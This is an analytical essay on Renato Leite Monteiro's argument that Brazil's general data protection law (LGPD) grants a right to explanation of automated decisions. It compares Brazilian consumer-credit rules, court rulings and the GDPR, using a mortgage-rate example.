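# Renato Leite Monteiro on whether Brazil's data protection law contains a right to explanation

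## The question Monteiro asked and the law before 2018

The Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018, is Brazil's general data protection law. It regulates what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people, including when they let a computer make decisions about those people. Lawyers disagree over whether a person affected by such a decision can demand an explanation of it. In *Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, Renato Leite Monteiro (2018) argued that they can, beginning with the example of a mortgage.

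In his example, someone asks a bank to finance a first apartment. The manager types the applicant's CPF (the Brazilian taxpayer number) into the bank's system, which fills in the rest of the form. The manager then asks for the price of the property, the down payment, the loan amount and the term. The system immediately produces an interest rate far above the one on the bank's billboards, too high for the applicant to take the loan. The applicant has no debts, has always paid on time and earns enough to cover a normal instalment, and so asks why the rate is so high. The manager can say only that the system calculates the figures and displays them, and that managers have no control over them.

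The bank may have a good reason for the rate, or somebody else's unpaid bill may have ended up in the applicant's file. The applicant has no way to find out, and apparently neither does the manager. Monteiro calls this problem opacity, meaning that people cannot check whether others are using their data legitimately and proportionately. He thinks machine learning makes it worse, because a system that adjusts its own rules can reach results its developers did not foresee.

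The Instituto Igarapé, a Brazilian think tank, published the paper in December 2018 as number 39 in its Strategic Articles series. The law was four months old, and the regulator meant to supervise it did not exist yet. Monteiro wanted to give the people who would apply the law an interpretation they could use, and he openly favored one that secured citizens' rights.

He was then a doctoral student in philosophy and general theory of law at the University of São Paulo and had taken an active part in the debates on the LGPD. In his later doctoral thesis on the same question, *Desafios para a efetivação do direito à explicação na Lei Geral*, Monteiro (2021) writes that Data Privacy Brasil, the training and research organisation he founded with Bruno Bioni, grew out of their friendship. He therefore wrote the 2018 paper as an insider who wanted the law to work.

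### Two rights that are easy to run together

Under the LGPD, the person whom the data are about is the data subject, and the company or public body that decides how to use the data is the controller. An automated decision is one that a machine reaches solely by processing personal data, with no human deciding. Monteiro adds in a footnote that people may still carry out the result, communicate it or check it. The manager who reads the rate off the screen therefore does not turn it into a human decision. (Checking is the awkward item on that list. Someone who checks a result and is free to change it seems to be doing at least some of the deciding.)

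Monteiro defines the right to explanation as the right to enough intelligible information to understand the logic and criteria used to process one's data. The right to review is the right to have an automated decision reconsidered. The mortgage applicant could get either without the other. A bank might disclose that the rate depends on income, postcode and payment history but refuse to reconsider it, or it might recalculate the rate, confirm it and give no reasons. In practice the applicant needs the explanation first, since it is hard to contest a rate without knowing how the bank reached it.

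Monteiro's definition of review requires a human reviewer, but a law could grant a right to review without requiring a human to do it. The word "explanation" also covers two different things. A system-level explanation describes how the bank's model works in general, including which kinds of data go in and what tends to push rates up. A decision-level explanation gives the reasons this applicant got this rate. Monteiro's definition of explanation, with its "logic and criteria", easily fits the system-level kind, but the applicant at the counter was asking for a decision-level explanation.

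### What consumers could already ask for

Monteiro examines the rules on consumer credit before turning to the LGPD, because he believes that the new law absorbed them. He concludes that the reasoning of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for questions of federal statute, should therefore guide how people interpret the LGPD. Much of his argument then depends on what the older rules gave borrowers.

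The oldest of these laws is the Consumer Code, Law 8.078 of 1990. Article 43 gives consumers access to the information that others keep about them in registers, files and databases, and to its sources. The records must be objective, truthful and written in plain language. Anyone who opens a file on a consumer without being asked to must tell the consumer in writing. A consumer who finds an error can demand its immediate correction.

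Monteiro also writes that the article limits the storage of consumer data to five years. But the limit applies only to negative information, such as a record of an unpaid debt, as his footnote quoting the article shows.

Under article 46, a consumer contract does not bind consumers if they had no chance to learn its content beforehand, or if its wording makes its meaning and scope hard to understand. Monteiro relies heavily on this rule to argue that if an automated decision creates a legal obligation, the consumer is entitled to know how the algorithm produced that obligation, including the criteria and the value given to each attribute.

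This reading stretches article 46, which is about the terms of a contract. A borrower can understand every clause of a loan at 14% a year and have no idea why the bank did not offer 9%. The mortgage applicant is in a worse position, having signed no contract from which article 46 could release them. Article 43 is a firmer basis, but it gives access to data and sources, which is less than access to reasoning. Monteiro may have had some of these doubts himself. In 2018 he wrote that the consumer's right "includes" understanding how the algorithm gave rise to the obligation, but when he reused the passage in his thesis, he changed the verb to "would include".

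### The Positive Credit Register Law

The second statute comes much closer to providing for an explanation. The Lei do Cadastro Positivo, or Positive Credit Register Law (Law 12.414 of 9 June 2011), regulates databases of people's payment histories. The register is "positive" because it records the bills people have paid as well as the money they owe. The hope was that lenders who could recognise reliable payers would charge them less.

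Monteiro calls four of the rights in article 5 the backbone of the right to explanation in consumer relations. The two most important are items IV and VI. Item IV is a right to know the main elements and criteria considered in the risk analysis, subject to business secrecy. Item VI is a right to ask whoever consulted the database, typically the lender, to review a decision made exclusively by automated means. The other two are a right to advance notice about the storage and purpose of the data, and a ban on using it for anything else.

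Item IV does grant a right to know the criteria, and nothing in its wording makes that right depend on a refusal of credit. But "main elements and criteria" describes the system as a whole, so a lender could comply by listing the half-dozen factors that matter most without telling applicants which ones counted against them. The secrecy exception could make the list even shorter.

Monteiro writes that a consumer who disagrees with the decision can ask for review by a person, "as guaranteed" in the list of rights, but item VI does not mention a person. A lender could argue that running the application through a second program satisfies it. In the same passage, Monteiro doubts whether a human decision would be any less biased than the machine's.

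Congress changed the 2011 law four months after the paper came out, through Complementary Law 166 of 8 April 2019. In the updated text, Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 12.414, de 9 de junho de 2011* (2011), items IV and VI stand exactly as Monteiro quoted them. Much around them is different:

- Database managers can now open a file on someone without asking first. They must normally notify the person within 30 days, and the person can have the file cancelled. When Monteiro wrote, the law required prior consent.
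- Managers may give lenders a person's score without permission, but the full credit history only with specific authorisation.
- People can see their own score free of charge and without giving a reason, and managers have ten days to supply both the score and the criteria under item IV.
- The right to advance notice in item V no longer extends to the recipients of shared data.
- A new article 7-A restricts what can go into a score. It rules out data with no link to credit risk, along with data on health, sex, ethnic origin and political or religious convictions. Managers must also publish their policy on collecting and using data for risk analysis.

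On balance the amendments helped Monteiro's case. People lost control over whether a file exists, but they gained a deadline for getting the criteria and a clearer list of forbidden inputs. Monteiro mentions the amendment in his thesis, though he still describes the law as based on prior consent and quotes the old wording of item V. He also toned down his claim about the law. In 2018 he counted the right to explanation among the new rights it created. In 2021 he wrote, more defensibly, that some of those rights favour the argument that such a right exists.

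### The STJ on credit scores

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to default. In the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul, credit scores led to about 80,000 lawsuits, according to the business law professor Ricardo Lupion (2015) in *O caso do sistema “credit scoring” do cadastro positivo*. The plaintiff in the case that reached the STJ as a test case for the others was much like Monteiro's mortgage applicant. He had no credit restrictions against his name but complained that his score still hurt him when he tried to buy on credit.

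He won at first, when a judge ordered the company in December 2012 to remove him permanently from the scoring system and pay him R$6,220 in damages. The state court upheld the ruling. According to Lupion's summary, the court found the whole practice abusive, partly because a consumer whom a shop turned away over a score could not find out why the system rated them a likely defaulter.

The STJ disagreed about the practice. On 12 November 2014, in Special Appeal (REsp) 1.419.697, it held that credit scoring is lawful and needs no consent. But it required that consumers who ask receive clarifications about the sources of the data and the personal information the scorer considered. Companies can be liable for damages if they use excessive or sensitive information, or if wrong or outdated data lead to an unjustified refusal of credit. The STJ's own summary of the precedent refers to protecting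 privacy and to "maximum transparency" in business dealings.

The STJ then condensed this into a súmula, a short formal statement of its settled case law. *Súmula 550*, adopted on 14 October 2015, lets consumers ask for clarification of the personal information that went into a score and the sources of the data behind it. Monteiro quotes it correctly and treats it as recognition of a right to explanation, but the right is fairly limited. Knowing the inputs is very useful if one of them is false, for example if somebody else's debt is in the applicant's file. If every input is accurate, the applicant still doesn't learn why they add up to a bad score. Item IV of the 2011 law goes further because it includes a right to know the criteria.

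A further STJ ruling, *Recurso Especial nº 1.304.736*, decided on 24 February 2016, dealt with consumers who sue to get this information. A consumer had sued a shopkeepers' association in Porto Alegre for the documents behind her score, and she lost. The court held that anyone bringing such a suit must prove at least that they were refused the credit they wanted because of their score, and that they had first asked the institution responsible for the scoring system, or tried to, and allowed it a reasonable time to respond.

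Monteiro reports this more loosely. He says consumers can sue to learn the criteria and the data if the criteria affected them when they tried to get credit, and gives a refusal as an example. He leaves out the prior request. He also treats the ruling as a condition on the right to explanation itself, which he then takes to exist wherever an automated decision has a specific impact on someone's life. The court was deciding only when a person has enough at stake to bring this particular kind of lawsuit. Súmula 550 does not require a refusal, so a consumer who has lost nothing can still write to the scoring company and ask.

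The difference matters for the mortgage because the bank offered the applicant a loan at an unaffordable rate rather than refusing one. Under Monteiro's wording, the applicant was plainly affected and could sue. Under the court's wording, a bank's lawyer would point out that there was no refusal, and a judge would have to decide whether an unaffordable offer amounts to one. The second condition is also somewhat circular, because consumers must show that the score caused the refusal before they can get the documents that may be the best evidence of it.

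### Credit and nothing else

The STJ has limited these precedents to credit scoring. In a later case about a database manager that passed people's registration details to third parties, the STJ (2024) noted that the 2014 precedent and Súmula 550 deal specifically with that subject.

Monteiro saw that limit in 2018, and it is why he thought a general law was necessary. But he overstates it once, when he writes that none of the people in the cases at the start of his paper could have asked for an explanation under the earlier law. The mortgage case involves credit, so the applicant could have invoked Súmula 550 if a score was used to set the rate. Article 43 of the Consumer Code also gives people access to their own data, and it is not limited to credit.

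His point holds for the other situations he describes: a health insurer that prices a policy from genetic data, a school system that sorts children into classes, software that discards a job application before any person reads it, and a program that helps to set a prison sentence. Under the rules he had surveyed, the people affected could not demand the criteria or ask for a review, because before the LGPD those two rights applied only to decisions about granting credit and calculating credit risk.

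## Monteiro's reading of the LGPD and the case against it

The LGPD covers personal data in every sector, so any right to explanation it contains would apply to a job applicant rejected by a program as much as to a mortgage applicant. But the phrase "right to explanation" does not appear in the statute. Monteiro infers the right by combining articles 6, 12, 19 and 20, some of which support his reading much better than others.

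### The provisions he relies on

Monteiro starts with transparency, one of the ten principles in article 6. Item VI guarantees people clear, precise and easily accessible information about the processing of their data and who is doing it, subject to commercial and industrial secrets. This guarantee is too broad to determine what a bank must write to a mortgage applicant. Monteiro uses it as the source of the more specific rights and as a guide to interpreting them.

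Article 19 is more specific and lets anyone ask a controller whether it holds data about them and ask to see that data. Under item II, the controller has 15 days to supply a clear and complete statement of where the data came from, the purpose of the processing and the "criteria used", again subject to secrecy. This duty applies whether or not a decision was automated. But a bank could take "criteria used" to mean its grounds for keeping someone's payment history, rather than how it turned that history into an interest rate.

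As worded in August 2018, Article 20 let people request review "by a natural person" of decisions that were based solely on automated processing and affected their interests. The article no longer contains the words "by a natural person". It expressly includes decisions meant to define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. Monteiro treats this list as a set of examples, and the word "including" supports his reading. An interest rate that makes an apartment unaffordable easily qualifies.

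His best evidence is the first paragraph of the same article, which requires the controller to provide, on request, "clear and adequate information" about the criteria and procedures used for the automated decision, again subject to commercial and industrial secrets. Under the second paragraph, if the controller withholds this information on grounds of secrecy, the ANPD, Brazil's data protection regulator, may audit the processing for discriminatory aspects. Monteiro describes the audit rather generously, writing that it is available when a controller refuses to explain and that someone can request it. The statute requires the refusal to be based on secrecy and does not mention a request by the data subject.

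The last provision in Monteiro's reading is article 12, which covers anonymised data, or data that nobody can link to a person by reasonable technical means. Such data normally fall outside the law, but the article's second paragraph makes an exception for data used to build the behavioural profile of a particular person, "if identified". For example, a bank might buy statistics on how reliably the residents of a postcode pay their bills. No resident can be identified from the statistics, but the bank uses them to assess a particular applicant.

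Monteiro thinks the applicant can ask for the anonymised data too. But article 12 provides only that such data "may" count as personal, and it doesn't specify who decides or when. Monteiro himself writes in the body of the paper that access "will" include the anonymised data, but in the conclusion that it "may". He also reads "identified" broadly enough to cover someone known only by a cookie, although article 12 omits the words "or identifiable", which appear in the law's general definition of personal data. This last problem doesn't affect the mortgage applicant, who gave the bank a taxpayer number.

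### What the mortgage applicant would get

Suppose the bank advertises 9% a year, but the system quotes 14% on a loan of R$300,000 over 30 years. In equal instalments, that is about R$3,360 a month instead of R$2,340. Suppose also that the system starts at 9% and adds 2.5 percentage points for an unpaid phone bill that is actually someone else's, 1.5 for the applicant's postcode, 0.7 for a short time in the current job and 0.3 for a small down payment.

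Monteiro's conclusion lists four entitlements. Applied to this loan, they look like this:

| Entitlement | Main basis in the LGPD | What the applicant would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the types of data, and the particular personal data, that feed the system | Articles 6 and 19 | A list with income, job history, down payment, postcode and the phone bill |
| Possibly, access to anonymised data used to enrich a behavioural profile | Article 12, §2 | The payment statistics for the postcode |
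| An explanation of the criteria, subject to secrecy | Article 19, II, and article 20, §1 | An account of how these facts bear on the rate |
| Review by a person, who must make clear which criteria they used | Article 20, main clause, and article 6 | A fresh decision by a bank employee, with the criteria behind it |

Monteiro himself adds the duty on the human reviewer. He derives it from the transparency principle, because Article 20 requires information about the automated decision and an employee's review is not one. This is sensible, since otherwise the employee could confirm the 14% without explanation.

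The entitlement to an explanation of criteria matters most here, and it could mean either of two quite different letters from the bank. In a system-level explanation, the bank would say that rates start at 9% and rise with the estimated risk of default, that the system considers payment history, address, employment and down payment, and that unpaid debts usually raise the rate most. It could send the same letter to every customer. In a decision-level explanation, the bank would tell this applicant that their rate is five points above the minimum, and that half of the difference comes from an unpaid phone bill and most of the rest from their postcode.

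The applicant will spot the mistaken phone bill from the list of data, without any explanation. Once the bank removes it, the rate falls to 11.5%, which is still well above the rate on the billboard even though every fact in the file is now true. The applicant cannot tell from the system-level letter whether to save for a larger down payment, wait another year in the job, or argue that a postcode is a poor reason to charge somebody more. The decision-level letter shows that the address costs the applicant five times as much as the small down payment.

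Real models rarely add up this neatly, because in a machine-learning system the effect of a postcode can depend on everything else in the file. Any division into points is therefore an approximation. In his doctoral thesis, Monteiro discusses a way around this, the counterfactual explanation proposed by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. The bank would report what would have changed the result, without explaining how the model works internally. Here, it would say that the rate would have been 11.5% without the phone bill. This should help people understand the decision, contest it and know what to change next time.

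In the thesis, Monteiro also separates "global" explanations of a system from "local" ones of a single decision, a distinction missing from the 2018 paper. He writes there that the kind a controller owes depends on context, including the type of system, the purpose of the explanation and its timing.

### The missing words

Franzolin, Monteiro and De Laurentis (2025) make the strongest case against him in *A (In) Existência de Um Direito à Explicação de Decisões Automatizadas*. (This Monteiro is Giovanna Voorn Monteiro, a different person.) They accept that article 20 obliges controllers to provide information, but point out that the LGPD never expressly grants a right to explanation. They also find the duty vague because the article does not specify which criteria or procedures a controller has to disclose.

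Franzolin and colleagues' more serious objection is that the European rules require a controller to give only a general description of its system, even after a decision, and that Brazil's position does not seem to be different. Before a decision, the controller can describe only the system because there is no result to explain yet. Afterwards, it could also give the reasons for the result.

The missing phrase is the weaker of these two points. If a bank must give a customer certain information whenever the customer asks, the customer has a right to that information, whatever the article calls it. A duty to give clear and adequate information about criteria and procedures also comes very close to Monteiro's own definition of the right. Some Brazilian lawyers simply treat the matter as settled by the text. Silva and Cruz, for instance, locate the right to review in the main clause of article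 20 and the right to explanation in its first paragraph. (Cruz has also written with Monteiro, so this is not a wholly independent opinion.)

One of the critics, Lucas Catib De Laurentiis, has conceded a version of the right in a second sceptical paper, which he co-wrote. In *Right to Explanation*, Lopes, De Laurentiis and colleagues (2025) call article 20's mixture of borrowed European provisions "complete chaos", but they still find two rights in the article: review and, "by derivation from this", explanation. They object that nobody knows what the right to explanation contains.

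Franzolin and colleagues also compare the LGPD with Bill 2338/2023, the artificial intelligence bill that the Brazilian Senate approved on 10 December 2024. The bill names a right to explanation, and they see the contrast as a sign that the LGPD lacks one. But a bill from the 2020s is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and its wording partly supports Monteiro. It describes an explanation as information about the "criteria and procedures" used, a phrase also found in the LGPD, which suggests that the LGPD already grants a right to an explanation. The bill then adds, among other things, the criteria and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to the affected person's situation. The senators had no need to add this if "criteria and procedures" already covered it, so the bill supports Monteiro's critics on how much the LGPD right includes.

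### Reading the provisions together

Monteiro concedes in his thesis that the LGPD does not expressly provide for a right to explanation, but he argues that one can derive it from the law's aims, principles and other rights. He relies heavily on three legal scholars, Souza, Perrone and Magrani, who base the right on the transparency principle, on rights of access to information, and on people's need for an explanation to use their other rights. Caitlin Mulholland and Isabella Frajhof, who wrote an early study of article 20, derive it from similar principles, including non-discrimination and people's control over information about themselves. They add that people may need an explanation to enjoy constitutional rights, for instance when an automated decision determines whether someone gets a student loan.

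The appeal to principles shows that a right to explanation would suit the law's purposes, but article 2 also lists innovation and free enterprise among the law's foundations, and a bank's lawyer can cite those against it.

The argument from use is much better. Souza, Perrone and Magrani argue that people cannot use review effectively unless they can point out errors or discrepancies, or say why a factor does not apply to them. The word "adequate" gives this argument some support, because information has to be adequate for some purpose, and in an article about review the obvious purpose is requesting a review.

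An applicant can request a review without knowing the reasons for the decision. They could write "this rate is too high, please look again", and the bank would have to look. But Mulholland and Frajhof note that the controller does not have to change the result, so what the applicant can say matters a great deal. "That phone bill isn't mine" gives the reviewer something to check. "I am about to move away from that postcode" might too, but the applicant would only think to say it if they knew the postcode had counted against them.

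Lopes and colleagues doubt that any of this helps people much. They call the European version of the right empty because people may not understand the information they receive, and even if they do, the decision may be no better for them. It is true that the decision may be no better, but appeals can fail too, and nobody considers the right to appeal empty for that reason. The worry about comprehension is more serious, but it applies mainly to accounts of a model's internal workings. People don't need to be programmers to understand that an unpaid bill added 2.5 points to their rate.

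### Do "criteria and procedures" include the reasons for one result?

If people need an explanation to contest a result, they clearly need an explanation of the specific decision. It is less clear whether article 20 obliges controllers to give one.

One European argument against a right to explanation does not apply to Brazil. The argument relies partly on the GDPR's reference to the "envisaged" consequences of processing, which suggests that the controller is describing something that has not happened yet. Franzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the Brazilian paragraph has no such wording. It refers to criteria and procedures "used for the automated decision", in an article about reviewing decisions already made. Souza, Perrone and Magrani likewise read the LGPD as giving access to information at any time, without the European dispute over timing.

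However, a bank can send a general letter after the decision as well as before it, and the ordinary meaning of "criteria" favours the bank. A teacher's marking criteria are the same for the whole class, unlike the comments on one pupil's essay. "Procedures" sounds even more general. Congress could have required the reasons for the decision, but it did not.

The most natural reading probably lies between the two letters. The information concerns the criteria used for *the* decision, so a bank should have to name the ones that played a part in this applicant's case, including the postcode and the unpaid bill. A list of everything the system can consider would not be enough. The text does not clearly require the bank to reveal how much each criterion counted. To require that, a court would have to rely on the word "adequate" and on the purpose of review. It could reasonably do so, but the wording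 leaves that choice open. Monteiro does not make the choice in his 2018 paper either. He writes that the explanation must cover the "logic" behind automated decisions, which would fit either letter.

Lopes and colleagues ask for more than Monteiro does. They argue that a decision with practical effects always involves ethical judgement, so a machine cannot make it alone, and that the person is owed transparency about the ethical and normative arguments behind it. On this view, the bank would have to admit to charging people by postcode and also defend the practice. That would be a valuable right, but the claim that a machine cannot make such a decision alone is hard to reconcile with Monteiro's bank manager, who had no say in the rate.

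### Secrecy and the optional audit

The exception for commercial and industrial secrets appears in all three provisions that promise information. Monteiro observes that the LGPD has no test for what counts as such a secret. He concludes that people must judge claims of secrecy case by case, and he leaves it to the ANPD, legal scholars and the courts to set the limits. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the bank will judge first and has an obvious interest in the answer.

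How good the bank's claim is depends on what the applicant asks for. A lender can plausibly say that its full formula is valuable to competitors. It is much harder to say that about the fact that a phone bill raised one person's rate. The thesis points the same way, noting that legal limits such as trade secrecy bear especially on explanations of how a system works. The exception therefore does most damage to the system-level answer, which is the easier one to get out of article 20, and less to the answer the applicant actually needs. (The line is not perfectly clean, since a competitor who collected enough individual answers might be able to reconstruct the formula.)

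If the bank pleads secrecy, the ANPD "may" carry out an audit. Mulholland and Frajhof note that the audit is discretionary, and Lima and Sá (2020), in *Inteligência Artificial e Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, argue that a controller can therefore risk an audit and claim secrecy every time. Lima and Sá also ask what protection people have when a controller refuses on some other ground, since the article does not clearly provide any. They would also like the regulator to be able to check whether an explanation is true, which the paragraph on audits does not cover.

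The incentives may be even worse than Lima and Sá suggest. Under this paragraph, a controller is exposed to an audit only if it pleads secrecy. A cautious bank would do better to send a page of generalities, which is not a refusal, and never mention secrecy. Even if there is an audit, its purpose is to look for discrimination. If the auditors find none, the applicant might still have no explanation, and somebody else's phone bill might still be in the file.

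Damages are a partial remedy. According to Lima and Sá, a controller with a valid claim of secrecy must still compensate people it has harmed. A private controller can avoid liability by proving that it did not break data protection law, but this may be difficult for a bank that refuses to disclose its criteria.

Lima and Sá also call article 20 timid because it covers only decisions made entirely by machine. A bank could let its managers take a quarter of a point off the rate and then argue that the article no longer applies. Monteiro answers in his thesis that a decision should still count as automated if no human took a meaningful part in it, and a quarter of a point on a 14% loan hardly seems meaningful. If a court sided with the bank anyway, the applicant could still request the "criteria used" under article 19, which applies whether or not the decision was automated. But article 19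 provides for no audit, and its criteria describe the processing in general, so the applicant would probably receive the system-level letter at best.

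## The European dispute and the claim that Brazil's law goes further

Monteiro claims that Brazil has a right to explanation and that this right is wider than the European one. He compares Brazil's law, the LGPD, with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union data protection law that helped to inspire it and has applied since 25 May 2018. The comparison was hard to make in 2018 because European lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right.

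### The European provisions

Three articles of the GDPR cover what a controller must tell people. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person concerned, article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, and article 15 lets people ask for the information. If the controller makes automated decisions, all three require it to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance of the processing and its "envisaged consequences" for the person.

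Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must still allow the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

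None of these articles mentions an explanation of the decision. That phrase appears only in recital 71, a passage in the law's preamble that guides interpretation but does not bind by itself. The recital repeats the safeguards of article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

### Two readings from 2017

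In 2016, the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman asserted that the GDPR created a right to explanation, and the idea spread quickly through the press. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it was wrong in their 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*.

They separate system-level from decision-level explanations, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. A controller can normally give the reasons for a decision only after making it, though they allow an exception for very simple models, which people could use to work out their own result if the controller disclosed everything. Most people understood the right as a decision-level explanation given after the decision, so they looked for a legal basis for that.

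Wachter and colleagues argue that Article 22 does not provide a right to explanation, because its binding list of safeguards leaves explanation out and a recital cannot add it. The omission also looks deliberate, since an earlier draft included the right and lawmakers did not adopt it. Articles 13 and 14 are duties to notify people, normally before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 is more promising because people can use it after a decision, but it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14. Wachter and colleagues conclude that it covers only how the system works, based on how European countries and courts had applied the equivalent right under the 1995 data protection directive. They call this a "right to be informed".

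They added that even a binding recital 71 would help few people, because it would apply only to fully automated decisions with serious effects. They warned that the GDPR might turn out "toothless" and recommended legislation to fix it.

Selbst and Powles replied later that year, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, that the dispute had overlooked the most relevant words, those about meaningful information on the logic of a decision. They argued that a right to this information is a right to explanation, whatever it is called, and that the "right to be informed" is therefore a right to one type of explanation.

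Selbst and Powles's main contribution is a test for whether information is "meaningful". The information must make sense to the person concerned, who presumably has no technical training, and it must allow that person to do something, such as contest the decision. At a minimum, people need to understand a decision well enough to tell whether they could bring a discrimination claim. Selbst and Powles prefer this practical test to one based on autonomy, which they think would be too vague to compete with a company's concrete interest in trade secrecy.

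They also think that a strict separation between systems and decisions misses the point. They dismiss it too quickly, because a controller that wants to disclose little will insist on that separation. They reject a fixed rule that controllers must name the principal factors behind a decision, since it might rule out useful complex models that controllers could explain in another way. The drawback of this flexibility is that a mortgage applicant would get whatever was enough to contest the rate, with no guarantee of a list of the factors that raised it.

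They have the better argument on the text, though. Lawmakers removed explanation from the safeguards in article 22, but that does not reduce what "meaningful information" requires in article 15.

### What Monteiro took from them

Monteiro cites both papers and sides with Selbst and Powles, who argue that the right follows from articles 13 to 15. He adds that nobody can contest a decision without understanding how the system behind it worked.

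He reduces the opposing case to a single point, that the word "explanation" is missing from the GDPR's binding text. The drafting history disappears, and so does the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a result. (His footnotes are no help to a reader who wants to check. At this point they lead, evidently through misnumbering, to an article on social credit in China and a British report on political campaigning.)

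This matters because his argument does not address the case he left out. He writes that explaining the logic is, in a way, explaining what *will* be done with the data, and is therefore a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues would agree with everything except the name, since they call the right to a description of what a system will do a right to be informed. The general letter that the mortgage applicant found so unhelpful is a description of this kind.

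### The Court's answer in 2025

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest of the information.

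CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court and lost in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had complied. CK challenged that decision, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

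The CJEU held that article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. It also used recital 71, which is not binding, to interpret the article.

The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which data it used. This duty applies even when the processing is complex. Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt went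 on to propose with Chris Russell.

A controller in the EU can therefore no longer answer such a request with a general description of its system. How much detail it must give is less settled. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a year's worth of scores for comparison, but the CJEU did not adopt that list or clearly require controllers to state the weight of each factor. A European mortgage applicant would learn that the bank had used the postcode, but perhaps not that the postcode added 1.5 points to the rate.

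The judgment does not bind Brazilian courts, but it weakens one of the arguments against Monteiro. Franzolin and colleagues reasoned that European law requires only a general description and that Brazilian law is probably the same. Their claim about European law is now wrong. The Court's phrase "procedure and principles" is also very close to "criteria and procedures" in article 20 of the LGPD, so a Brazilian judge could read article 20 as requiring an explanation of the individual decision without interpreting it more broadly than the Court interpreted European law.

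The EU has since added an express right to an explanation in article 86 of its AI Act. People can ask for the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it, if the decision relied on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. Unlike article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. It applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems.

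### Is the Brazilian right wider?

Monteiro gives two main reasons for saying that the LGPD goes further than the GDPR. The LGPD covers some anonymised data, and it lacks the European exceptions for contracts and consent. Neither reason is very strong, and he leaves a better one out of his conclusion.

Wachter and colleagues noted that article 22 could be either a prohibition on automated decisions or merely a right to object to them. Monteiro treats it as a right to object. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, about a German credit-scoring company, the CJEU read it as a prohibition in principle, so a company needs one of the article's exceptions before it can automate a decision of this kind. The LGPD contains no such prohibition, so a Brazilian company can automate the decision, and the person can ask for a review afterwards.

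When the contract exception applies, the European applicant is no longer protected by the prohibition but keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, which Article 22(3) guarantees in both of the situations that Monteiro counts against the GDPR. The duty to explain also remains. A European in the worst case he describes is therefore about as well off as a Brazilian was under the LGPD as Congress passed it. Monteiro mentions the rights to human review and contestation in the same paragraph as the exceptions, but he does not notice that they resolve his objection.

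He also overestimates the consent exception, which he thinks covers most online services because users accept their privacy policies. Article 22 requires explicit consent, and accepting a privacy policy is hardly explicit consent to an automated decision. He does not discuss the exception for decisions authorised by law, which would have helped his argument. Article 22(3) does not apply to those decisions, and the authorising law only has to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. Brazil's original article 20 would have provided a human reviewer for those decisions too.

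Monteiro has a point that Brazil's law goes further on anonymised data, but the difference is small. The LGPD may treat such data as personal when a company uses them to profile an identified person, and the GDPR has no equivalent clause. However, the CJEU noted that the "logic involved" can concern the use of "personal data and other data". A European bank that raised someone's rate because of anonymous payment statistics for a postcode could therefore have to explain that it did so. A Brazilian applicant in the same position might also get to see the statistics, if a court accepted Monteiro's reading of article 12.

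The better reason for saying that Brazil's law goes further is its lower threshold, which does make the Brazilian right wider. Article 22 of the GDPR requires legal or similarly significant effects, whereas article 20 of Brazil's law requires only that the decision affect the person's interests. An app that charges one customer slightly more for delivery affects that customer's interests, but probably not significantly enough for article 22.

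The difference between the two laws may be smaller in practice than in their wording, since CK's case was about a contract worth €10 a month. The *SCHUFA* judgment narrowed it further for credit. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Brazil's Article 20 reaches a similar result more directly by listing decisions that define someone's credit profile.

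### How the human reviewer disappeared

Monteiro's comparison went out of date in the same month his paper appeared. On 27 December 2018, President Michel Temer issued Provisional Measure 869. Provisional measures have the force of law immediately but lapse unless Congress converts them into statutes. This one created the ANPD, whose absence Monteiro had regretted, and deleted the words "by a natural person" from article 20.

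Congress tried to put human review back when it converted the measure into law. It left the main clause of article 20 as Temer had rewritten it but added a third paragraph requiring a natural person to carry out the review. The ANPD was to regulate the details, taking into account the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its data processing.

President Jair Bolsonaro signed the rest of the bill as Law 13.853 on 8 July 2019 but vetoed that paragraph, and Congress let the veto stand. He argued that subjecting every automated decision to human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups, and would reduce the supply of consumer credit. This objection somewhat overstates the paragraph's effect, since it allowed the ANPD to be more lenient with small companies.

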